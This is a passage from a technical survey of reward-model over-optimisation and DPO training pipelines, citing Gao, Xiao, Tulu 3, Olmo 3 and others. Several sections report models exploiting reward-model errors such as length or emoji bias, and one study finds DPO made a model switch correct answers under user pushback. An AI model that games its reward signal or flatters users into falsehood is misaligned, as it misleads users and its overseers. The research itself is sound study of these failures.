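| 200 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 87% | −0.5 |

### Over-optimisation under best-of-n

Gao and colleagues measured how far a reward model's scores can be trusted under heavy selection. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and used them to pick the best of $n$ responses. As $n$ grew, the quality of the selected responses, as scored by the large model, first rose and then fell. This pattern is called over-optimisation. The curve

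$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

fitted the results well, with the KL divergence taken from the standard best-of-n formula. They chose this curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

According to the curve, best-of-n over-optimises slowly. Quality returns to its starting level at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 samples, quality would return to its starting level at about 5 million. DPO may reach the decline with far fewer samples, because a low beta makes its target more selective than its data. For example, at a beta of 0.01, training on best-of-5 responses paired with separate SFT draws leads towards the best-of-401 policy.

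Independent normal noise cannot produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In their experiments, the reward models were trained on responses from the same policy whose responses they later scored. Selection alone can therefore cause this problem, by picking responses that are rare in the training data.

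*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how much harder one can usefully select responses with more preference data. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and used them to select the best of $n$ responses, with $n$ up to 8,192. The highest quality reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 improves quality as much as going from 6,000 to about 85,000. The exact form is uncertain, because a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992. The paper's theory implies that $n$ should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt.

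### Reward models on newer models' responses

Training in rounds also changes the responses that the reward model has to score. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) says that the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it has not been trained on responses like the latest chat model's. To keep the reward model up to date, Meta collected human comparisons of the latest version's responses before each new round. Its reward models were also less accurate when the two responses being compared were close in quality, as the best few of a large sample are likely to be.

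*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how its reward model's accuracy changed over successive rounds. The team at Meta built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and retrained the reward model as new batches of human comparisons arrived. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the human label; chance is 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | Sept. 2024 batch | Oct. batch | Nov. batch | Dec. batch |
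|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Accuracy was 72% or higher on the newest batch in the training data, and 55% to 62% on later batches. When annotators chatted with the characters live instead of judging recorded conversations, the September model scored 50% to 51% on later batches, no better than guessing.

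The table is strong evidence that retraining was necessary, but weaker evidence that newer policies caused the drop. If they had, the September model's accuracy should have fallen with each batch as the policy moved further away, but it fell at once and then stayed level. The batches may also have differed in their prompts, and the high figures all come from batches that contributed training data.

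The same project also over-optimised a model during reinforcement learning, and that model went into production. The reward model preferred version 12's responses to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In a test with real users, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward model win rate above 65% as a warning. For rejection sampling, they compare features such as length and emoji use between accepted and rejected responses, to catch any that drive selection without improving quality.

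A reward model's accuracy on a public dataset can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will score a particular policy's responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the policy's own were poor at guiding reinforcement learning and tended to cause over-optimisation. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, observed an error of this kind in ArmoRM, a widely used public reward model. Its developers had reduced its bias towards long answers on UltraFeedback responses, but the bias returned on other kinds of responses.

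However, accuracy does not always fall. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated an AI judge on other models' answers and used it to train Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B model. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. These questions had an answer key, and the correctness of unfamiliar responses may be easier to judge than their general helpfulness.

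New human labels are the most direct remedy, but two papers try to do without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This requires knowing how likely the SFT model was to write each response. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model using unlabelled responses from the current policy. Both papers report better results than ordinary RLHF.

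Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning over a fixed total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each round, adds a benefit proportional to $\log k$. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the first, and that the distances covered in each round add up. It also implies that refreshing the reward model does not reduce the effect of ordinary noise in the scores.

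### Best against worst as samples increase

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more samples improve DPO. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they fine-tuned themselves and one instruction-tuned by the developer. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. They scored the responses with ArmoRM, then used DPO to train each model on its highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

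More samples did not steadily raise the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for any of the four models. The fine-tuned Llama's win rate fluctuated, and the fine-tuned Mistral's declined. The instruction-tuned Mistral's improved slightly before it declined. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's declined most clearly, and the results for that model also cover 2 and 400 samples.

| Samples per prompt | no DPO | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
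|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, % | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

To find out which side of the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses per prompt from 200 samples: the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. These allow 21 pairings, and they trained each of the four models on every pairing, 84 runs in all. In most cases the best pairing had the chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one two below. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual method with five samples. A repeat with 400 samples, covering 11 pairings, gave similar results:

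| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4 | – |

The main problem was the rejected response. Replacing the lowest-scoring response with one two standard deviations below the mean added 7 to 11 points. The two options for the chosen response mostly gave results within 3 points of each other, so an overrated top response cannot explain most of the decline. Xiao and colleagues call the position two standard deviations below the mean crucial, but rejected responses anywhere from that position up to the mean worked about equally well when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one.

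Training on pairs with similar scores worked badly, though no pairing left a model worse than before DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* when they trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one each with large, medium and small score gaps. Neither experiment separates the effect of the gap from that of response quality.

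Xiao and colleagues say that using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one fails because the policy overfits. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst response keeps growing with the number of samples, and they argue that the DPO loss then saturates. But the DPO loss is computed from the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so their argument also has to assume that the policy can separate pairs with a wide score gap more easily. Training loss was lowest for best-against-worst pairs, which supports this assumption.

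But the size of the gap cannot be the whole explanation. If scores were normally distributed, the best and worst of 60 responses would be about 4.6 standard deviations apart, and that pairing had a win rate of 43.0%. The best of 400 and a response two standard deviations below the mean would be only slightly further apart, at 5.0, but their win rate was 49.1%.

The worst of 60 normally distributed scores would also average only 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, too close to the successful position to explain a loss of 6 points. A likelier explanation is that real scores have a longer lower tail, produced by broken or irrelevant responses. Pairs containing such a response would mostly train the model to avoid failures it rarely makes. Variation between training runs may also explain part of the difference.

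### Best of n against worst of five

Xiao and colleagues address this by increasing the number of samples only for the chosen response. The chosen response is the best of all $n$, and the rejected one is the worst of five random responses. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores were normally distributed, the worst of five would average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but their results suggest that it works nearly as well.

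With this rule, three of the four models kept improving from 5 to 200 samples, though sometimes by less at each step. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved up to 100 samples, then got slightly worse at 200. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the Llama test with a different reward model, Skywork, the gains levelled off.

The gains require far more sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 49.1% when each training pair combined the highest-scoring of 400 responses with one scoring two standard deviations below the mean. That is 3.9 points higher than the usual method achieved with five samples, but it took 80 times as many. It is only 0.9 points above the 48.2% that other researchers had reported for the same model with DPO and five samples.

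### Random pairs against best and worst

Matrenok and colleagues, who used DPO as a baseline for their own alternative, report that DPO sometimes does better when the developer does not select responses. The model wrote six responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained it with DPO on either the best and worst of the six or two picked at random. In both cases, ArmoRM decided which response in the pair was better. The table gives the trained models' average ArmoRM scores on new prompts. The responses in the Magpie-Air dataset come from a stronger Llama model. In half the runs, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's chosen responses.

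| Model and prompts | Fine-tuned first | Best and worst of six | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | no | 0.1761 | **0.1804** |
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | yes | 0.1904 | **0.1907** |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | no | **0.1820** | 0.1810 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | yes | **0.1891** | 0.1883 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | no | **0.1491** | 0.1485 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | yes | **0.1452** | 0.1436 |
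| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | no | **0.1484** | 0.1458 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | yes | **0.1480** | 0.1454 |

Before correction for length, random pairs scored higher only for Llama on Magpie-Air, and only one of the two leads there was more than marginal. Matrenok and colleagues' length correction shrinks that lead from 0.0043 to 0.0010, but it also puts random pairs slightly ahead for Mistral on Magpie-Air. All these scores come from the reward model that selected and labelled the pairs, so they cannot be used to tell whether harder selection exploited that model's errors.

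A random pair ranked by a reward model is the same as the best and worst of two samples, which Xiao and colleagues also tested. They too used UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM, but had GPT-4 judge the results. Choosing the pair from five samples beat using two for all four of their models, by 0.9 to 13.4 points. The two papers agree that moderate selection helps on UltraFeedback, and the only evidence favouring random pairs comes from Magpie-Air.

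## Fine-tuning on selected samples before DPO: staged pipelines and stale pairs

Developers can train a model to imitate selected responses as well as use them in preference pairs. In many pipelines, they first fine-tune the model on the best of n responses to each prompt, then run DPO. Fine-tuning changes both the policy and the reference in the DPO loss. Any pairs collected before this step are stale by the time DPO begins, because an earlier checkpoint generated them.

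### What fine-tuning does to existing pairs

In the three-answer example, perfect fine-tuning on best-of-4 answers cuts the probability of A from 60% to 13% and raises B to 53% and C to 34%. The table shows how often each pair occurs as the best and worst of four answers before and after this fine-tuning.

| Pair | Drawn before fine-tuning | Drawn after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 52% | 11% |
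| C over A | 33% | 32% |
| C over B | under 2% | 48% |
| No pair (all four the same) | 14% | 9% |

A is the rejected answer in 98% of the old pairs, but the fine-tuned model already seldom gives it. Lowering A's logit by 1 would have shifted 24 percentage points of probability to the other answers before fine-tuning, but shifts only 8 afterwards. The model's main remaining weakness is that it answers B more often than C. The old pairs do little to correct this and may make it worse at first, because B is the chosen answer for 52% of prompts and C for only 34%.

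The DPO gradient weights do not correct for this. The developer has just reset the reference, so every old pair starts again at a weight of one half, as if the model had learned nothing about A.

Stale pairs still move the model in the right direction, but they add little. Suppose each chosen response is a best-of-4 answer, each rejected one is a separate draw, and beta is 0.1. Without the fine-tuning stage, the density-ratio formula gives the best-of-31 policy as DPO's target. Starting from the fine-tuned model with the same pairs moves the target only to best-of-34. Redrawing the pairs from the fine-tuned model moves it to best-of-124, because the best of four new answers is as good as the best of 16 old ones. By the reward model's scores, these policies would beat the original SFT model 96.9%, 97.1% and 99.2% of the time. Redrawing adds only about two percentage points because the win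 rate is already close to 100%, and a target that selective depends heavily on the reward model being right.

### Redraw, fine-tune first or accept the mismatch

Redrawing the pairs from the fine-tuned model removes the staleness at the start of DPO. It requires another round of sampling and scoring, which takes little work for short chat answers scored by a reward model, but much more when people supply the labels or each response is a long task. *OffSeeker* took this route for its research agent. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 filtered attempts by proprietary models, then sampled new attempts from the fine-tuned model and built the DPO pairs from those. DPO raised the score on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, from 47.6% to 51.5%, which is four more correct answers on the usual text-only set of 103 questions.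 The experiment shows that the sequence works, but it did not include training on pairs from any other source, so it does not show that redrawing was necessary.

A developer who wants to keep the old pairs can instead fine-tune on the chosen responses in them before DPO. This moves the reference model towards the data, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended for public datasets, and requires no new samples or labels. But the model may learn to imitate those responses even if they are no better than its own. Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to LeetCode programming problems, and its average pass rate fell from 20.9% to 18.8%. DPO raised the same model's rate to 30.2%. Ren and Sutherland found that long fine-tuning on the chosen responses also makes DPO more likely to lower their probability.

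Accepting the mismatch requires no extra work up front. It makes most sense when the labels are good and hard to replace, or when the differences between the responses matter more than their source.

### How much the mismatch costs

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift on DPO with SafeRLHF, a dataset in which each pair has one label for helpfulness and another for safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to SafeRLHF. They scored the results with SafeRLHF's official evaluation models, measuring helpfulness relative to the model released alongside SafeRLHF.

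| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on new pairs, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
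| DPO on new pairs, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning before DPO raised the final safety rate by 16.4 points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a smaller distribution shift. But they fine-tuned on safe responses, not on the chosen responses, so this stage also taught safety directly. The paper later lists a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with a safety rate of 52.1%. If the improved run started from that model, fine-tuning alone contributed 10.5 points, and DPO's contribution rose from 13.8 points to 19.7. That 5.9-point increase would be a better estimate of the effect of changing the reference model.

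Filtering the data had a larger effect than changing the reference model. Dropping pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe added 24 points, even though the remaining pairs still came from the same outside models. The filtered old pairs gave a higher safety rate than one round of new pairs from the fine-tuned model. The new pairs also differed in that a reward model labelled them instead of people.

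The extra fine-tuning barely changed PPO's safety rate, which was 99.5% without it and 99.6% with it, but helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 4.47. PPO trains on the current policy's own responses, so a gap between the starting model and the dataset can affect it only through the reward model.

On Anthropic HH, Xu and colleagues compared DPO on the dataset's pairs with DPO on self-generated pairs. A reward model not used in training gave the first an average score of 0.611, the second 0.678, and PPO 0.718. The two DPO models differed much less when GPT-4 compared each with the SFT model. It preferred the first in 53% of comparisons and the second in 54%.

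DPO failed worst on competitive programming. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote 1,000 programs for each problem in the CodeContests dataset and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems this way. After one epoch of DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and produced many meaningless snippets. It solved 3.2% with DPO on new pairs and 22.4% with PPO.

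New pairs also failed to help on APPS, an easier programming dataset, where DPO lowered the largest model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%. When none of the model's five attempts at a problem passed the tests, however, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen response, so the pairs for the hardest problems were cross-source. DPO can work on code, as the LeetCode result shows, so the collapse probably depended on these particular pairs and settings. PPO was also sensitive to its settings. A basic version cut the APPS score to 18.0%, and PPO reached 44.4% only after three changes to the algorithm.

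### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta fine-tuned on selected samples before DPO existed. According to *Llama 2*, training through the fourth version of the chat model consisted only of fine-tuning on the best of several samples. The team then added PPO on top of the fine-tuned checkpoint. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples. The smaller models were trained on its answers, so their samples were off-policy throughout.

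*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pipeline with DPO in place of PPO. Meta ran it six times, and each round went roughly as follows:

1. Annotators compared two responses to each prompt, written by two different models from earlier rounds. Sometimes they also edited the better one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best chat model so far wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
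4. Meta fine-tuned the original pretrained model, not the latest chat model, on these responses and on other data, much of it synthetic.
5. DPO trained the result on the newest comparisons, leaving out those in which annotators saw little difference.

The model that entered DPO had therefore generated neither response in its pairs. The mismatch was probably modest, because recent Llama models generated both the fine-tuning targets and the pairs. Meta fine-tuned the new model to imitate the previous round's best answers, which brought the reference model closer to the models that generated the pairs. Meta used only the newest batches for DPO, to keep the data close to the policy, but trained the reward model on all the batches. It also added a term to the DPO loss to keep the chosen responses likely.

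Meta tried PPO as well, and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

Meta also found some limits to fine-tuning on selected samples. The 8B and 70B models improved at coding when they trained on a larger model's output, but training the 405B model on its own code did not help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta checked the code by running it. A strict filter on code responses initially lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many hard prompts, so Meta revised some of the hardest responses until they passed. Meta dropped rejection sampling for tool use because it brought no gains.

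### Tulu 3 and its test of on-policy data

The Allen Institute for AI published a fully open pipeline in *Tulu 3* (2024) that runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For each DPO prompt, four models drawn from a varied pool write one answer each. GPT-4o rates the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow the instructions. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one becomes the rejected response.

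Most of the models that wrote the responses are outside models. About 7% of the pairs for the 8B model (19,444 of 271,409) are labelled "on-policy". In each of these pairs, the SFT model wrote one response and an outside model wrote the other.

*Tulu 3* tested whether the SFT model's responses help by comparing three datasets built from the same prompts. In the first, outside models wrote every response. In the second, an initial version of the 8B SFT model wrote one response in every pair. The third mixed the two types of pair so that each model contributed equally. Including the SFT model's responses improved the average benchmark score after DPO. *Tulu 3* calls the second dataset "strictly on-policy", but a different model wrote the other response in each pair, so the test did not cover pairs in which the SFT model wrote both.

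The table gives average scores at each stage. The team used the development benchmarks while designing the pipeline and kept the unseen ones for a final check.

| Model and benchmarks | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, development | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| 8B, unseen | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| 70B, development | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 70B, unseen | 41.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

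DPO produced most of the improvement after fine-tuning. It took 10 hours on eight GPUs for the 8B model, compared with 65 hours for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, had a narrower purpose because it rewards only responses that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. It raised the 8B model's score on the MATH benchmark from 42.0 to 43.7.

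The team also tried the full hybrid. The model wrote several responses to each fine-tuning prompt, and a judge picked the best one for imitation and left the rest for DPO pairs. The gains were too small to justify the computation. Results were much better when the judge could also pick the original response from the dataset, which suggests that the best new sample was often worse than the original. Publicly available judges had difficulty picking the best candidate. Drawing new pairs during DPO did not help in early tests.

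### Delta learning

*Tulu 3* relies on strong models to write the chosen responses and to judge them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether DPO needs either. Their hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, even when neither is better than what it already writes. More precisely, they say that there are preference pairs with two properties:

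- Fine-tuning on the chosen responses does not improve the model, because they are no better than its own.
- DPO on the same pairs makes the model better than the chosen responses.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two sets of pairs. For the first, they took UltraFeedback and removed all responses from models about as strong as the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, or stronger. The second paired the 8B model's own answers with the 3B model's. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

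| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning on weak models' chosen responses | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same weak pairs | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The gains from DPO are under one point, but fine-tuning on the weak responses did much worse. Reversing the pairs lowered the score, so the gains did not come simply from running DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses is the wrong way to deal with a mismatch in a case like this, because it would have lowered the score by almost eight points before DPO began.

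A simpler experiment measured quality by the number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs trained the model to favour more headings and included no example of a response with too many.

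Geng and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression, that the difference between two poor teachers can point in the right direction even when each teacher alone is misleading. Suppose that along the direction of the correct answer, the better teacher's weights measure −0.1 and the worse teacher's −0.3. A student that imitates the better teacher moves the wrong way, but subtracting the worse teacher's weights from the better teacher's gives +0.2. The rest of the difference is noise, and they prove that a strong student improves with high probability despite it.

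The main test replaced the Tulu 3 preference data but kept its prompts and its 8B SFT model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model generated every chosen response, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version generated every rejected one. No judge compared the responses, since the larger model's are usually better. The resulting model matched Tulu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks. Generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the original computation, and the method avoided roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings.

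The model being trained wrote none of the responses, so this success is hard to reconcile with the view that stale or outside pairs are always a handicap. It also seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that the size of the gap matters most once the chosen responses are not much worse than the model's own. But Pan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, where a judge rates the whole answer and its style, while most of the benchmarks in the delta learning experiments test knowledge, mathematics, coding or instruction following. Imitating good answers may raise the judge's ratings more than it raises scores on those tests.

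### Olmo 3 and what else the model learns

The Allen Institute adopted delta learning for its next open model family, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The stages overlap more than in earlier pipelines because the team mixes instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of pretraining. In one comparison, this raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7. The team then applies supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

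Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, break down the DPO data of the 7B model:

- For 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one.
- For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 open models.
- The remaining 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

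They then tested for an unintended effect by asking the model factual questions, telling it that its correct answers were wrong, and counting how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. Yet the DPO data contain no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the data are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of these.

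The density-ratio formula predicts such an effect, since Qwen3-32B gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels cut this to 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

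Which models wrote the responses mattered more than which model was being trained. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the Tulu 3 preference data with the same two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled during DPO, whereas it had fallen slightly with the official version. Using many models to write the responses seems safer in this respect, because one model's habits are less likely to separate chosen from rejected responses. Training only on Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs still raised the rate, but by less than half as much as the full dataset.

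### DPO and online reinforcement learning in recent pipelines

The open general-purpose pipelines described here added reinforcement learning after DPO rather than replacing it, partly because DPO provides a better starting point. In the Tulu 3 experiments, reinforcement learning reached the same training reward from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point, and starting from the stronger model usually gave better test results. Researchers were still following this order in late 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran Olmo 3's stages with one epoch of DPO on the original pairs and a final stage of 450 steps of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses by the current model to the same prompt.

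Web research agents have moved further towards online reinforcement learning. Of the eight other systems in *OffSeeker*'s overview, seven train online, six of them after an offline stage. *OffSeeker*, from January 2026, stops after DPO. The table compares its gains with those of two agents that used reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The gains are on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, and its Chinese version.

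| Agent | Stage after fine-tuning | BrowseComp | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 10.6 → 12.8 | 24.2 → 26.6 |
| DeepDive-9B | reinforcement learning | 5.6 → 6.3 | 15.7 → 15.1 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | reinforcement learning | 24.4 → 35.3 | 28.3 → 44.1 |

The OffSeeker team concludes that strong agents do not need online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker matches or beats several agents trained that way, but WebSailor-v2 gained far more from reinforcement learning than OffSeeker did from DPO. WebSailor-v2 is also a larger model trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of similar size to OffSeeker trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher than OffSeeker on both versions of BrowseComp but lower on GAIA.

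Cost is the stronger argument for DPO here. In the team's trial, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The paper lists the search cost of its offline training as zero, but that excludes the searches needed to collect the data. At the paper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches and an average of 11.2 tool calls per task, searches for the 33,000 fine-tuning attempts would have cost up to about $370. The saving comes from reuse, because other researchers can train on the same attempts without paying for the searches again, although those attempts are off-policy for their models.

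## Drawing new samples during training

Pairs drawn just before DPO become stale as the policy learns. A developer can replace them during training by repeating four steps:

1. Copy the policy's current weights into a separate generator.
2. Have the generator write two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
3. Have a reward model, an AI judge or people pick the chosen and rejected responses.
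4. Take $s$ DPO steps on these pairs, then start again.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the main variants by $s$, the number of training steps between copies of the weights. Offline DPO copies the weights once, before training, so $s$ is infinite. Iterative DPO copies them after each full pass through the prompts, semi-online DPO does so more often, and online DPO does so at every step. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to label under a fixed budget, uses "online" more broadly, to include samples from a recent policy.

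### What resampling costs

With 60,000 prompts and two responses to each, a single batch requires 120,000 responses and 60,000 labels. Three rounds over the same prompts require three times as many. Updating the generator more often within a round doesn't require more responses, but fewer of them can be generated in advance. In online DPO, each step has to wait for responses from the newest weights. In semi-online DPO, the generator can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ steps in parallel.

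Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation. Running both at once also takes extra memory, because the generator needs a stable copy of the weights while training changes the other copy. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the generator's copy need not double the memory used for training, since it doesn't include the optimiser's data and can be stored at lower precision.

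Human labelling sets a tighter limit, because annotators can label one large batch per round but can hardly keep up with new pairs at every step. Online DPO therefore usually relies on a reward model or an AI judge. Pan and colleagues point out that calling either one often is expensive, and suggest generating a single batch from the current model before starting or resuming DPO.

### A controlled comparison of online and offline training

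Online training with a reward model gains no new information about what people want if the reward model learned from the same pairs that offline training uses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether online training still does better than offline training in this case. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for people and relabelled public preference data. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online runs first used the pairs to train a second preference model, the same size as the policy, which then labelled new pairs from the current policy at every step. Both used IPO, the variant of DPO with a finite target.

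The four tasks were summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues used the 11-billion-parameter model to judge each policy's responses against those of a strong fixed baseline. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, which they treat as a measure of how much each method has optimised the policy.

Win rates rose and then fell on every task as the KL divergence grew, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four tasks. Their lead was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning cannot explain this lead, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. However, online training used more computation.

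They then tested five possible explanations.

Online training might outperform offline training simply because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on the same pairs in random order did little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. The order of the pairs therefore mattered as well as their content. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that samples can come from a slightly outdated policy.

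**Data quality.** The offline responses might be too poor. Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model on pairs in which both responses came from the final online policy, which was much better than the SFT model, but the SFT model improved only slightly. IPO, like DPO, learns from the difference between two responses, so a strength that both share gives it no signal. In the three-answer example, a dataset of B–C pairs contains no evidence that A is worse than either. Pan and colleagues got good results from pairs of strong responses, but with a model ten times larger.

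**Classification accuracy.** Separate preference models identified the preferred response more accurately than the implicit rewards of same-sized policies did. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they identified the preferred response in the original pairs slightly less than half the time, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. None of the policies could rank its own samples much better than chance.

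**The type of loss.** Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three tasks they report, but unlike with IPO, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. One likely reason is that fine-tuning only raises the probability of the responses it trains on, which helps at any point in training. A contrastive loss also lowers the probability of the worse responses, which can do harm through the squeezing effect when they are already unlikely under the current policy.

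Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, reached higher win rates, but online training still did best. On two of three tasks, training on shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training as the policy grew. The gap closed more slowly with ordinary offline data, so larger models may depend less on the order of the data but still need the right responses in it.

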